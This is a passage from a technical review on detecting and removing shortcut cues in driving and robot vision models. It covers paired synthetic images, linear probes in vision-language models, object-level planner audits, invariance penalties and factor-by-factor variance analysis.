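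The evidence map of the copy with the shortcut put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as the patch's area would predict, versus 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The copy with the shortcut also had an evidence distance from the original network 2.1 times as large as the other copy's. This is good evidence that, at least for steering, the maps can reveal a cue that outputs alone would not. A similar construction did not work for YOLOP.

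But this control compares two networks on the same image, while the measure is meant to compare one network on two images. The failure that matters in practice is a single network that uses the road in the real frame and some artefact in the synthetic one. A preliminary test of this planted shortcut cues in the synthetic images, but produced no significant response in DFF or C-DFF. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to how they planted the cues, using a simpler gradient-based stand-in that optimises something different from the actual search. That is plausible, but they have not yet rerun the test with cues designed for the actual search.

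They did find that DFF rose steadily for all three systems as they pasted a stronger cue into the synthetic images. But they point out that almost any disturbance of an image raises DFF, whether or not it is relevant to driving. So a large DFF between a real frame and its synthetic copy is not enough to show that the network has taken a shortcut in either image.

### One scene in nine kinds of light and weather

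Pairs that differ only in light or weather avoid much of this difficulty, because we can interpret a change in the output without first deciding what each image gives evidence for. Real recordings can only approximate such pairs. For *ACDC*, the best-known collection, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove each route again on a clear day. They matched frames by GPS position, so paired images have roughly the same viewpoint but entirely different traffic. They also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass is another difference between a rainy image and its clear partner. They built the collection to train and test segmentation networks in bad conditions. The clear images helped their annotators label murky regions, which doesn't require exact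 pairs.

*PairedGTA* (Chianese, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) produced much closer pairs with the video game GTA V. Its program picks a location, positions the car and camera, and places up to three vehicles or pedestrians on valid stretches of road or pavement. It stores this arrangement, then rebuilds it and captures an image for each of nine conditions (day, sunset or night, each with sun, rain or fog). A set of nine images takes about 34 seconds on an ordinary gaming computer. The researchers advise checking the results by eye because the game sometimes puts objects in unexpected places.

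They tested eight segmentation networks trained on real streets, using images from more than 100 locations. The game doesn't provide pixel labels, so they used the confident predictions of the strongest network, SegFormer-B5, on the sunny daytime image as the reference. The score for a class is the percentage of its reference pixels that a network still assigns to it in the changed image. The table gives SegFormer-B5's scores for some of the 17 classes.

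| Class | Day, rain | Sunset, clear | Night, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.0 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| Building | 90.6 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| Car | 91.9 | 97.8 | 84.7 |
| Person | 88.2 | 77.3 | 89.0 |
| Traffic sign | 88.0 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Sky | 98.8 | 98.5 | 41.4 |
| Average of all 17 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 53.2 |

For this network, 100 minus the score is the pixel flip rate. At night, the network gave large surfaces other than the sky the same labels as before, but it changed the labels of most traffic signs. Riders, motorcycles and bicycles scored zero at night, which lowers the average, but these scores may be based on very few examples because at most three objects were added per location.

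The other seven networks averaged between 37.1 and 66.4 in rain and between 17.7 and 51.4 at night. These figures include any disagreement with SegFormer-B5 that already existed in sunshine, so they are not flip rates. Comparing each network with its own sunny prediction would have removed that disagreement.

### When a shifted camera looks like a fragile model

Chianese and colleagues also tested how much exact pairing matters. For each clear daytime image, they counted the pixels that a network confidently labelled as car or as person, took the 25 images with the highest counts, and checked whether the night versions kept the same order. For cars in the game images, the rank correlation was 0.991 with SegFormer-B5 and 0.824 with Mask2Former. For people in the ACDC recordings it was only 0.300 and 0.259, and the correlations for cars there were also lower than in the game. Pedestrian counts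 can hardly stay the same when different people are on the street in the day and night recordings. Game scenes are also simpler than real streets, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the difference comes from pairing.

A small camera displacement between the two images can distort a pixel-by-pixel comparison. As in the projection formula used for the generated cars, an object *W* metres wide at distance *Z* covers *fW*/*Z* pixels. If the second camera stands half a metre to one side, facing the same way, the object moves by *f* × 0.5/*Z* pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide therefore moves by their own width at any distance, and a car 1.8 metres wide moves by 28% of its width. Even a network that labels both images perfectly would appear to keep none of the pedestrian's pixels, 72% of the car's and nearly all of a wide building's. Labels for narrow objects would appear least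 reliable, as one would also expect if the network really did perform poorly in the dark.

Comparing two clear-weather drives along one route, matched in the same way, would show how much disagreement comes from misalignment alone. Only disagreement beyond that level could count as an effect of weather.

Pairs of real and rendered images have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. According to the October study, imperfect matching inflates its distances. The November study calls its 96 pairs "exact-geometry", but it selected them by matching image dimensions, which doesn't guarantee that every tree is in the same place in both images. More careful reconstruction helps. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recreated Korean drives in a simulator modeled on the real districts' roads, buildings and terrain. They replaced each recorded vehicle with the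 most similar model in a library and aligned the two at the corner nearest the laser scanner, the only corner the scanner had measured directly. Differences in vehicle size and ground height still left errors. The team corrected the scanner's height and tilt by matching the ground in both versions, but this can't correct the length of a vehicle model.

Each cell in an evidence map covers about 78 pixels of a frame 1,248 pixels wide, so small shifts have little effect on the map, but a building in the wrong place can still change it. Buildings lost importance for all three systems in the October study, and they are among the objects that Gaidon and colleagues had placed by hand. The cause could be how the rendered buildings look or where they stand. Rendering the clones again with the buildings moved slightly and their textures unchanged would show how much of the loss position alone can produce.

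## Finding scene features inside driving models

An evidence map shows where in an image a small change would alter a model's output, but not what the model has detected there. To find that out, researchers examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes. In March 2026, Theodoridis and colleagues studied the activations of small vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. They asked the models simple questions about simulated streets, such as which of a truck's indicators was flashing, and looked for the answer in the activations of every layer.

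### Matched sets of streets

The study covers four concepts, each in two versions: whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is present, how many there are (zero to four), where something is (which indicator is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on), and which way a pedestrian or bicycle is heading. For each version, the group used CARLA to render sets of images that differed only in the concept. The sets covered up to ten towns, several kinds of weather and distances from 5 to 50 metres, with 500 images per answer at each distance.

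These are state-change pairs, but the same method would work for a nuisance factor such as paint. Even exact matching can't separate a concept from whatever necessarily comes with it. Four barrels add more orange to the image than two, so a classifier that seems to count barrels could be measuring the amount of orange.

All the models have fewer than four billion parameters, because a car's computer can't run much larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models. VST, tested in two versions, was trained for spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA for driving. In each, an image encoder computes a list of numbers for every small patch of the image, and a projector converts these lists into inputs for a language model, which processes them together with the question.

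### What a linear probe finds at each stage

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For a question with two answers it computes

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a constant, and it picks one answer if *z* is positive and the other if not. Since a probe can only weigh and add, high accuracy means that the activations encode the concept in a simple form. Theodoridis and colleagues tested their probes on a town that they had not used for training. They also rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfection 100%, and the percentages in the next three paragraphs use that scale.

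At 5 to 20 metres, probes detected a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the encoder. They did worse at 30 metres and beyond, where a barrel measures only 34 × 43 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 image. Accuracy partly recovered in the language model's layers, where probes also counted objects more accurately. For pedestrians at 10 metres in Ovis2.5, counting accuracy rose from 67.6% to about 87.8% between layers 12 and 16.

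Probes for the truck's indicators scored close to zero throughout the encoder when the researchers averaged the activations over all patches, which discards their positions. In the middle of the language model, accuracy at short range jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on the encoder reached about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. So the encoder preserves the light's position, and the language model, which also receives the question, turns that into "left" or "right".

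No such jump occurred for the direction of travel. At short range, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL kept enough spatial detail to show which way a bicycle was heading, but the language model did not turn that detail into a clear signal. Training for spatial reasoning or driving made little difference to any of these patterns.

### Failures to encode and failures to answer

The language model chooses its first word from the activations at the last position of the text, so the group trained another set of probes on those activations and compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers. The table gives ordinary accuracy at the shortest distance, first for the model's answers and then for the probe.

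| Question | Ovis2.5 | InternVL3.5 | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present? | 99% / 100% | 87% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| How many barrels? | 87% / 98% | 74% / 96% | 82% / 97% |
| Which indicator is on? | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 89% |
| Pedestrian's direction? | 50% / 65% | 53% / 63% | 50% / 67% |
| Bicycle's direction? | 49% / 84% | 50% / 79% | 50% / 79% |

Theodoridis and colleagues call a failure perceptual when the concept is not linearly encoded at this point, and cognitive when it is encoded but the answer is still wrong. The failure on the pedestrian's direction is mostly perceptual. InternVL3.5's failure on the indicators is clearly cognitive, because its answers were no better than guessing even though a probe could read the right one almost every time. A better encoder might help with perceptual failures, but not with cognitive ones.

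The comparison favours the probe, which learned from hundreds of labelled examples of one question while the model had none. The wording of the question also affects the result. Ovis2.5 identified the indicator correctly in every image when the prompt listed the possible answers and included an instruction to reply with a single word. When the researchers left out those instructions and compared the probabilities of the two answers, it scored 50%. Some cognitive failures may therefore arise when the model chooses a word for its answer, for instance because "none" takes probability away from "no". The researchers found signs of this effect in several cases, but it did not explain the failures on the bicycle's direction.

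### A direction for one factor

Matched images can also show how a network represents a factor. Suppose a layer has two activations, and an image of a blue car on a country road gives (1, 1). Repainting the car red adds (2, 1), and moving the scene to a town adds (0, 3).

| | Country road | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Blue car | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Red car | (3, 2) | (3, 5) |

Within each pair, subtracting the blue image's activations from the red image's gives (2, 1) in both places, because what the two images share cancels out. The activations move in this direction when only the paint changes.

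Now suppose a researcher has unpaired images, with 90% of the red cars in towns and 90% of the blue ones on country roads. The average for red is (3, 4.7) and the average for blue is (1, 1.3), so the difference is

(2, 3.4) = (2, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 3).

Most of the second number comes from the town. We can score an image along this supposed colour direction by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. A blue car in town then scores 15.6 and a red car in the country scores 12.8, so the blue car counts as redder. Along the paired direction, the blue car scores 6 and the red car scores 8, which is the right order. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such a mixed direction entangled, and warns that a test of one concept will then include the effect of the other.

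In a real network, repainting changes the activations differently from scene to scene, so a researcher would average the change over many pairs. If every scene appears once in each colour, this average equals the difference between the average activations for the two colours.

A probe's weights may not point in this direction, even with matched data. In the example, the weights (1, 0) separate red from blue perfectly, yet repainting moves the activations along (2, 1). In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this discrepancy using pairs of images with and without an added feature, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. In every convolutional layer they compared, the difference between the groups' average activations was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the groups better.

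### Why finding colour is not enough

Suppose the network with two activations computes its score for "braking" as *v* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the last layer's list of weights. Repainting the car red changes *h* by (2, 1), so it changes the score by *v* · (2, 1). With *v* = (1, 0), the score rises by 2, and the network may have a colour shortcut. With *v* = (1, −2), the score changes by 2 − 2 = 0, so the paint has no effect on it. A probe can detect colour equally well in both cases, because the activations are the same.

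Experiments on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water, show that how well a network encodes a feature can differ greatly from how much it relies on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on images that showed every bird in its usual habitat. It got only 38.4% right in the worst combination of bird and background. On plain grey backgrounds, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining only that layer, on a small set without the correlation, greatly reduced the problem. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that such retraining leaves the background as easy to decode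 as before. A probe for the background would therefore give the same result before and after retraining.

To establish a shortcut, a tester must show that the output changes, either between two images with the same underlying state or after an edit to the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes information about a property from a language model's activations and measures the effect on its predictions. It found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). Activation patching, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), copies part of the activations from one input into the model's run on another.

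These edits can miss part of the property or damage something else, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets out to measure both faults. *Amnesic Probing* includes a useful control, which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that changes the output just as much, the original edit's effect has little to do with the property.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the models use the probed concepts by adding the probes' weights to the activations while the models described an image. They counted a case as a success if at least one of five steering strengths changed the concept in the description and left the rest accurate. Steering towards "no pedestrian" worked in 94% to 100% of usable cases, depending on the model. Turning one barrel into two worked in 43% to 71% of cases for the five models with enough usable cases. For DriveFusionQA,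 turning one pedestrian into two worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes predicted the number of pedestrians well.

The successful steering results are good evidence that these directions can affect what the models write. They are weaker evidence that the models normally use these directions, since strong steering may produce activations that no real image would. A stricter test would steer with the activation differences between paired images and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length.

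### Auditing a planner object by object

In *CADET*, a June 2026 audit, Guo, Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by removing objects from a driving planner's internal list. A planner is a network that outputs the path a car should follow. Many current planners represent each object they detect, such as a pedestrian, with a list of numbers called a **query**, stored along with the object's estimated position, size, speed and type. The group erased one query at a time and recomputed the path. Like action drift, the change in the path measures influence, not error.

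The audit's score combines influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter. Let *r*ᵢ be the change in the path when query *i* is missing. Its influence *I*ᵢ is *r*ᵢ divided by the largest such change in the frame, so the most influential object always gets 1. The physical estimate is

ρᵢ = *c*ᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is the detector's confidence, πᵢ measures how far the object overlaps the car's corridor now or in the near future, τᵢ rises as a collision gets closer, and ωᵢ is a weight for the type of object, higher for vulnerable road users. The score is then

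*PCR*ᵢ = *I*ᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ).

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. It had no effect in the main tests because they gave only one estimate per object. The program sets the score to zero if ρᵢ is at least 0.6. It flags any object that scores above 0.5. A roadside mailbox with an influence of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.05 scores 0.855, so the program flags it. The car ahead, with an influence of 1 and a ρ of 0.8, scores zero and is not flagged.

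The group first tried this on 400 schematic scenes with a hand-written planner that braked for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts. Flagging by influence alone found 92%, but only 34% of its flags were correct, because the planner also responds strongly to real hazards. An object's relevance in these scenes is defined largely by whether it is in or near the car's path. The physical estimate also defines relevance this way, so some of the agreement is built in.

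Guo and colleagues found a similar circularity in their first measure of success. They deleted the objects with a low ρ and checked that the path stayed the same. A program that had already erased all of those objects scored a perfect 1.00, regardless of what the planner relied on. They replaced this measure with a test that inserts a new irrelevant object. Erasing the flagged queries raised stability on that test from 0.82 to 0.97.

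Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a planner trained on real driving, on 81 frames from the nuScenes dataset. Objects that could physically matter changed the path by 0.046 on average and irrelevant ones by 0.005, a ratio of about 9.5. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed it by 0.048 on average. They conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a relevant one.

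That comparison overstates the problem because it sets the largest of dozens of values in each frame against an average. The scaling of influence adds to the overstatement. In one breakdown, only 64 of the 4,016 queries counted as relevant, so at least 17 of the 81 frames contained no relevant object. Something in each of those frames still gets an influence of 1, however little it changes the path.

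Erasing the flagged queries increased the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The group takes the small change as proof that this distance can't detect shortcuts. The increase may also mean that some of the erased objects were useful, and a test in which the planner drives the car would help to decide.

### How far to trust the physical rule

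Because ρ is multiplied by the confidence of the planner's own detector, a motorcycle directly ahead that is detected with only 30% confidence gets a ρ of 0.3, assuming a weight of 1. If it is also the most influential object in the frame, it scores 0.7 and the audit flags it as a shortcut. The study's guarantee that the audit never flags a plausible hazard therefore covers only objects detected with enough confidence.

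People also find relevance hard to judge. In *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five people watched each of many recorded drives and marked every road user they thought influenced the car. Of the road users marked by at least one person, 24% were marked by only one. Roelofs and colleagues note that stationary objects can matter too, and that removing one object at a time can miss a real cause. If two pedestrians block the road, the car must still stop when either one is erased, so neither appears to influence it.

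In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) determined who was relevant by re-running crowd simulations with people removed, rather than by using geometry or human judgement. This revealed indirect effects. In one example, an elderly pedestrian makes another walker change course, and that walker slows the person whose path the model has to predict. Removing several neighbours at once also often changed that person's path, even when removing any one of them alone had no effect. Re-running the scene is a better way to define relevance than measuring distance from the car's corridor, but it depends on how realistically the simulated people react.

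Even a perfect physical rule would miss the braking-car shortcut. The car ahead matters, so its query has a high ρ and the audit sets its score to zero, whether the planner relies on the brake lamp or the paint. To tell which, a tester could render the scene with the car in red and in blue, then copy the red car's query into the planner's run on the blue scene. If the rest of the scene stays the same and the planned path changes, the planner is using paint information from the query.

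## Training on one traffic state rendered many ways

Developers can use fixed-state pairs to train a model as well as test it. One option is same-label training, which puts both images of a pair in the training set with the same correct answer, as in the repair of the CSIRO robots. Another is to add an invariance penalty to the loss.

### What the two methods demand

Let *x* and *x*′ be the two images, *y* the right answer and *f* the model's output. For a model that predicts a quantity, the same-label loss for one pair is

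*L*_same = ½ ( ‖*f*(*x*) − *y*‖² + ‖*f*(*x*′) − *y*‖² ).

With an invariance penalty, the loss is

*L* = *L*_task + λ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖²,

where *L*_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *L*_task may itself be the same-label loss, or it may use only one of the two images.

The methods are closer than they look. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rewrite the same-label loss using the average of the two outputs, *m*, and half their difference, *d*:

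*L*_same = ‖*m* − *y*‖² + ‖*d*‖².

The same-label training loss therefore already increases with disagreement. Adding the penalty gives ‖*m* − *y*‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖*d*‖², which has the same target but gives disagreement more weight.

Suppose the correct steering angle is 10° and the model outputs 12° for one image and 6° for the other. Then *m* = 9 and *d* = 3, so the same-label loss is 1 + 9 = 10. Adding the penalty with λ = 1 raises the loss to 1 + 45 = 46. If the model outputs 6° for both images, the loss is 16 with or without the penalty, because the outputs are the same. Like the flip rate, the penalty is zero for a model whose output never changes, so training still needs the task loss. But the penalty needs no labels, so it can also be used on images whose correct angle is unknown.

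In the braking-car example, same-label training shows the model every scene once in red and once in blue. Domain randomisation varies the colour across different scenes, so it breaks the link between colour and braking only on average.

### Penalties on features

The penalty can also compare the features φ that an inner layer computes, as λ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖². This is stricter, because outputs can match when features differ. In the earlier network with two activations, repainting a car changed the activations by (2, 1), but the last layer's weights of (1, −2) cancelled the change. The output penalty for that network is zero, while the feature penalty is λ(2² + 1²) = 5λ for every pair. To bring the feature penalty to zero, the layer must stop encoding colour altogether, even if another output needs colour to recognise fire engines.

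However, training seldom brings a penalty to zero, and the stricter demand can then give a worse result because later layers can amplify the remaining difference. A network could even shrink all its features to a tenth of their size, which cuts the penalty to a hundredth, and restore the output with weights ten times as large in the next layer.

In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) tried the penalty at each depth of a small network trained on data with a perfect spurious correlation. They then measured the network's error on data without the correlation.

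| Where the penalty applies | Error without the correlation |
|---|---|
| Input (no effect) | 0.184 |
| Layer 1 | 0.083 |
| Layer 2 | 0.098 |
| Layer 3 | 0.0018 |
| Output | 0.0010 |

The feature penalty at layer 3 removed about 99% of the error, so their conclusion that reshaping a network's features does not block a shortcut is too strong for feature penalties.

Paired training predates these studies. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error on simple games, such as balancing a pole. The agents earned rewards only in a version with one fixed appearance, and a penalty discouraged the last hidden layer from producing different features for a recoloured copy of the same moment. These agents performed better on new background colours than agents trained by domain randomisation, but in the pole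 game both kinds did badly on backgrounds darker than any in training. Penalising differences in the output instead made learning harder as λ grew, probably because the penalty competed with the reward, so the best place for a penalty may depend on how the model learns. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, used no simulator. They trained an image generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background, then combined the parts at random and labelled each image by its shape. Training on these images raised a classifier's accuracy on digits with misleading colours from 35.9% to 95.1%.

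### BEVLight: one junction in five kinds of light and weather

*BEVLight* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses same-label training to teach a network to choose traffic-light phases from drone images. A phase is a set of traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. The network receives five consecutive overhead images, a mask for each lane and the junction's list of phases. It computes features for each lane, combines them into features for movements and then for phases, and scores each phase. Because the same scoring rule applies to any list of phases, one network can serve junctions with different layouts.

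Eight graduate researchers supplied the labels by controlling simulated junctions through a web page. Every 10 seconds they ranked all available phases. Wang and colleagues kept only sessions in which the person achieved a shorter average wait than MaxPressure, a standard rule that favours movements with much more traffic arriving than leaving. These sessions contained more than 5,000 decisions, or about 14 hours of control.

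The platform stored the position of every vehicle at each decision, so the group could render the same traffic in the morning, at noon, at dusk, in afternoon rain and in rain at dusk. The vehicles, the junction and the human ranking are the same in all five versions, so any two form a fixed-state pair. The network trains on all five without an invariance penalty.

Before the network learns to choose phases, it learns to predict the queue length, number of vehicles and vehicle positions for each lane, and the queue length and number of vehicles for each movement. The simulator supplies the correct values. A network trained only on rankings of phases could treat a junction with three waiting cars and one with twelve as identical, because the same phase may be best for both. Having to predict counts and queues forces it to distinguish them, which guards against a network that ignores appearance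 by ignoring the traffic as well. The counts are also the same in all five renderings, so a network that mistook dark patches of wet road for cars would be penalised in the rainy versions.

In the second stage, the network learns to predict the phase the person chose and, with a separate weight, the full ranking. For the ranking, a phase with rank *r* out of *K* gets a target share proportional to exp(−*r*/*K*). With four phases the shares are 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%, so favoring the second-best phase is penalized less than favoring the worst. The loss in this stage no longer includes the counts and queues, so the network could lose some of that information.

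### What BEVLight's tests measured

The group tested the network in closed loop, meaning that its decisions changed the simulated traffic it saw next. The 16 scenarios covered eight junctions modelled on real ones, each with two signal plans, and all used traffic patterns absent from training. Four scenarios also had new signal plans, and another four were at new junctions. Compared with eight other controllers, BEVLight had the shortest average wait in 12 of the 16 scenarios. Four of the other controllers were learned and received exact traffic data from the simulator. At one new junction, BEVLight's average wait was 7.95 seconds, against 8.48 for the best competitor and 22.49 for a fixed schedule.

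BEVLight's waits were also 7–9% shorter than those of two systems that estimate the traffic from images and pass the estimates to a separate controller. Its lead in any single scenario is less certain because each figure averages only two traffic patterns. In one scenario its wait was 18.10 seconds against 18.52, but the standard deviation between its own two results was 7.13 seconds.

These results don't measure the benefit of re-rendering, because Wang and colleagues did not train a version on a single appearance. The scenarios differ in traffic, signal plan and layout, and the results are not broken down by light or weather. The researchers removed three other parts of the method one at a time: the way the network pools features over a lane, the traffic predictions and the ranking targets. Adding the traffic predictions cut the average wait in one scenario from 29.03 to 18.20 seconds and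 in three others by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. To measure the benefit of re-rendering, they could train one network on all five renderings and another on noon images alone, for the same number of steps, and compare waiting times and flip rates at night, which neither network would have seen.

The group also ran BEVLight on drone recordings of four real junctions in Songdo, South Korea, without further training. The researchers judged its choices by eye, and they looked sensible. At one junction, it favoured east–west traffic, then switched to north–south three seconds later, when the east–west traffic had cleared. Because the traffic was recorded, it could not respond to these choices. At the two sites with the fewest queues, the network's error in counting queued vehicles was larger than the error from always guessing zero. Zero is a good guess on a nearly empty road, but the result still suggests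 that the network's ability to read traffic carried over only partly to the real recordings. Appearance may not be the only reason, since the real drones flew at 140–150 metres and the simulated one at 100.

### Same labels and the penalty compared

Huang and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for BEVLight, with camera position as the nuisance factor. They took recorded moments from simulated robot-arm tasks and rendered each from the usual camera and from a displaced camera, which gave 338,575 pairs. The right movement is the same in both views as long as the arm and the objects remain visible. They trained the same pretrained network in different ways and measured how often the arm completed its task.

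| Training | Usual camera | Moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Pairs with the same labels | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Pairs with the same labels and an output penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| The same, but the penalty compares different states | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Same-label training adds 63 points, and the penalty adds another 7.4. In the bottom row, every image still has its correct label, but the penalty pushes the network towards making the same movement in every state. Too strong a penalty also lowers the success rate when the pairs are valid. In an earlier version of the method, the success rate with moved cameras fell from 81.1% at λ = 0.05 to 68.1% at λ = 0.5.

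The moved cameras in this test came from the same range of positions as those in training. When Huang and colleagues left part of that range out of training, the penalty still helped with cameras that were farther away, farther round to the side or more sharply rotated. It lowered success from the usual position and from cameras higher than those in training. On a real arm viewed from new camera positions, the network with the penalty succeeded in 67 of 90 attempts, compared with 48 of 90 for same-label training alone.

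Smaller errors in the pairs also hurt performance. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-rendered recorded states for robots with two cameras and kept the recorded actions as labels. When they drew the target 10 cm from its true place in one camera's training images, success fell by about 5.5 points. Giving the two cameras different textures, lighting or target colours barely reduced success on average. So for these robots, an edit has to keep objects in the right place, but the two views need not match in colour or light.

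### Predicting sound from video

Xu and colleagues used the penalty on networks that predict the sound of an event from a video. They built artificial data in which the sound never depends on colour, but each event always has its own colour during training. In one version the event is the direction in which a blob moves across eight frames. In another it is a handwritten digit, and each digit has its own musical tone. To make a pair, the program renders the same motion or digit in a randomly chosen colour. The network learns the correct sound from the original only, and an output penalty with λ = 1 discourages it from predicting a different sound for the recoloured copy.

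The table gives the share of predicted sounds that matched the right event when colour was no longer related to it.

| Event | Guessing | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a moving blob | 12.5% | 52% | 100% |
| Handwritten digit | 10% | 16% | 93% |
| Direction of a moving digit, short and noisy motion | 12.5% | 21% | 99.5% |

On ordinary test data, where colour still matched the event, all six networks were right at least 98% of the time. The penalty visibly reduced accuracy there only for the still digits, from 100% to 98%.

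The shortcut appeared only under certain conditions. The network without a penalty was right every time when the moving digit travelled far and the frames were clean. Exceptions in the training data also reduced the error. In a simpler version of the task, the error on data without the correlation was 0.182 when colour always matched the event in training, and 0.0026 when 5% of the training examples had a random colour. Exceptions are so effective here because the event is always visible, unlike the hidden brake lamp.

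When every video had a recorded sound, same-label training did about as well as the penalty, with an error of 0.0012 against 0.0011. When only 2% of the videos had one, the penalty did better (0.0036 against 0.0055) because it could also use the silent videos. Huang and colleagues found that the penalty helped even with full labels, probably because their task is harder and same-label training leaves more disagreement to remove. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pairs that differ in how a robot's commands are encoded. Training on both encodings restored accuracy, and the penalty then raised worst-case agreement from 0.779 to 0.995.

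The results were less clear for MMAudio, a large pretrained model that generates sound for real videos. Turning a video grey changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, but adding random noise of the same strength did so in 60%. The model seems sensitive to almost any disturbance, so these changes are poor evidence of a colour shortcut. Xu and colleagues then trained it further with a recolouring penalty and tested it on a separate set of videos. The share of cases where removing colour changed the type of sound fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, while the share for swapping colours barely changed. The share for playing the video backwards also fell, from 58.3% to 43.1%. Reversing a video changes the motion and often the correct sound, so the penalty may also have made the model less responsive to the event.

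### Nuisance factors that nobody listed

Making a pair requires knowing which factor to change. Xu and colleagues prove that a network has learned the right rule if it fits the training data and ignores the nuisance factors. The proof assumes that the edits cover every nuisance factor that predicts the answer and change nothing else. They call the case where these factors are unknown the central open problem.

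Without a known factor to vary, there is no second image to compare, so they tried to remove the shortcut through the network's design. One design passed the video through a very small internal code, in the hope that only the event would fit. Another split the code into a part used for the sound and a part used only for the picture. When colour and event were unrelated, the two designs had errors of 1.155 and 1.119, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 1.042. The penalty had reduced this error to 0.010.

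The designs failed because the training data didn't favour storing the event over storing the colour. There were eight equally common events, each with its own colour, so a code for either one takes three bits and predicts the sound perfectly.

A penalty that leaves out one nuisance factor can be no better than no penalty. In a test with three nuisance factors that each predicted the event perfectly, the error was 0.160 with no penalty, 0.171 with one factor covered, 0.201 with two and 0.0001 with all three. The network relied on whichever factors the penalty didn't cover. But when each factor matched the event in only about 80% of cases, covering one of the three cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

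Some methods work without naming the factor, but they need several training sets in which its link to the answer differs. The best known, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a rule that works equally well in all of them. In Sauer and Geiger's hardest digit test, where textures on both the digit and the background revealed the label, it reached 11.3% accuracy with two training sets and 76.8% with five. Training on recombined images reached 85.7%. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for needing variety: if the training sets are too alike, the data cannot determine which features are safe to use.

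A simulator makes the search easier because its settings are a list of candidates, and a script can vary all of them. But the list leaves out patterns in how the scenes were written, such as the cones that mark every roadworks site in CARLA's stock scenarios.

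## Penalties that move a model's reliance from one factor to another

When Xu and colleagues penalised reliance on one of three perfect nuisance cues, the error did not fall, because the network could still use the other two. Sarkar reports a stronger effect that he calls sensitivity transfer, where a penalty aimed at some factors makes a network more sensitive to others. The evidence comes from auditing a generator's settings one factor at a time, and it is weaker than it appears from the figures.

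### An audit factor by factor

The audit borrows from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that Ronald Fisher set out in 1935. The tester generates images that combine the factors' settings according to a plan, records the model's loss on each image, and runs an analysis of variance for each factor. This compares how much the average loss differs between a factor's settings with how much the loss varies among images that share a setting. For a factor with *k* settings and *N* images,

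*F* = [ Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − *m*)² ÷ (*k* − 1) ] ÷ [ Σⱼ Σᵢ (ℓᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ)² ÷ (*N* − *k*) ],

where ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on image *i* at setting *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of images at that setting, *m*ⱼ is their average loss and *m* is the overall average. A factor with no effect has an *F* of about 1.

Suppose three images in dim light have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and three in bright light have losses of 3, 4 and 5. The average losses are 2 and 4. The numerator of *F* is 6 and the denominator is 1, so *F* is 6.

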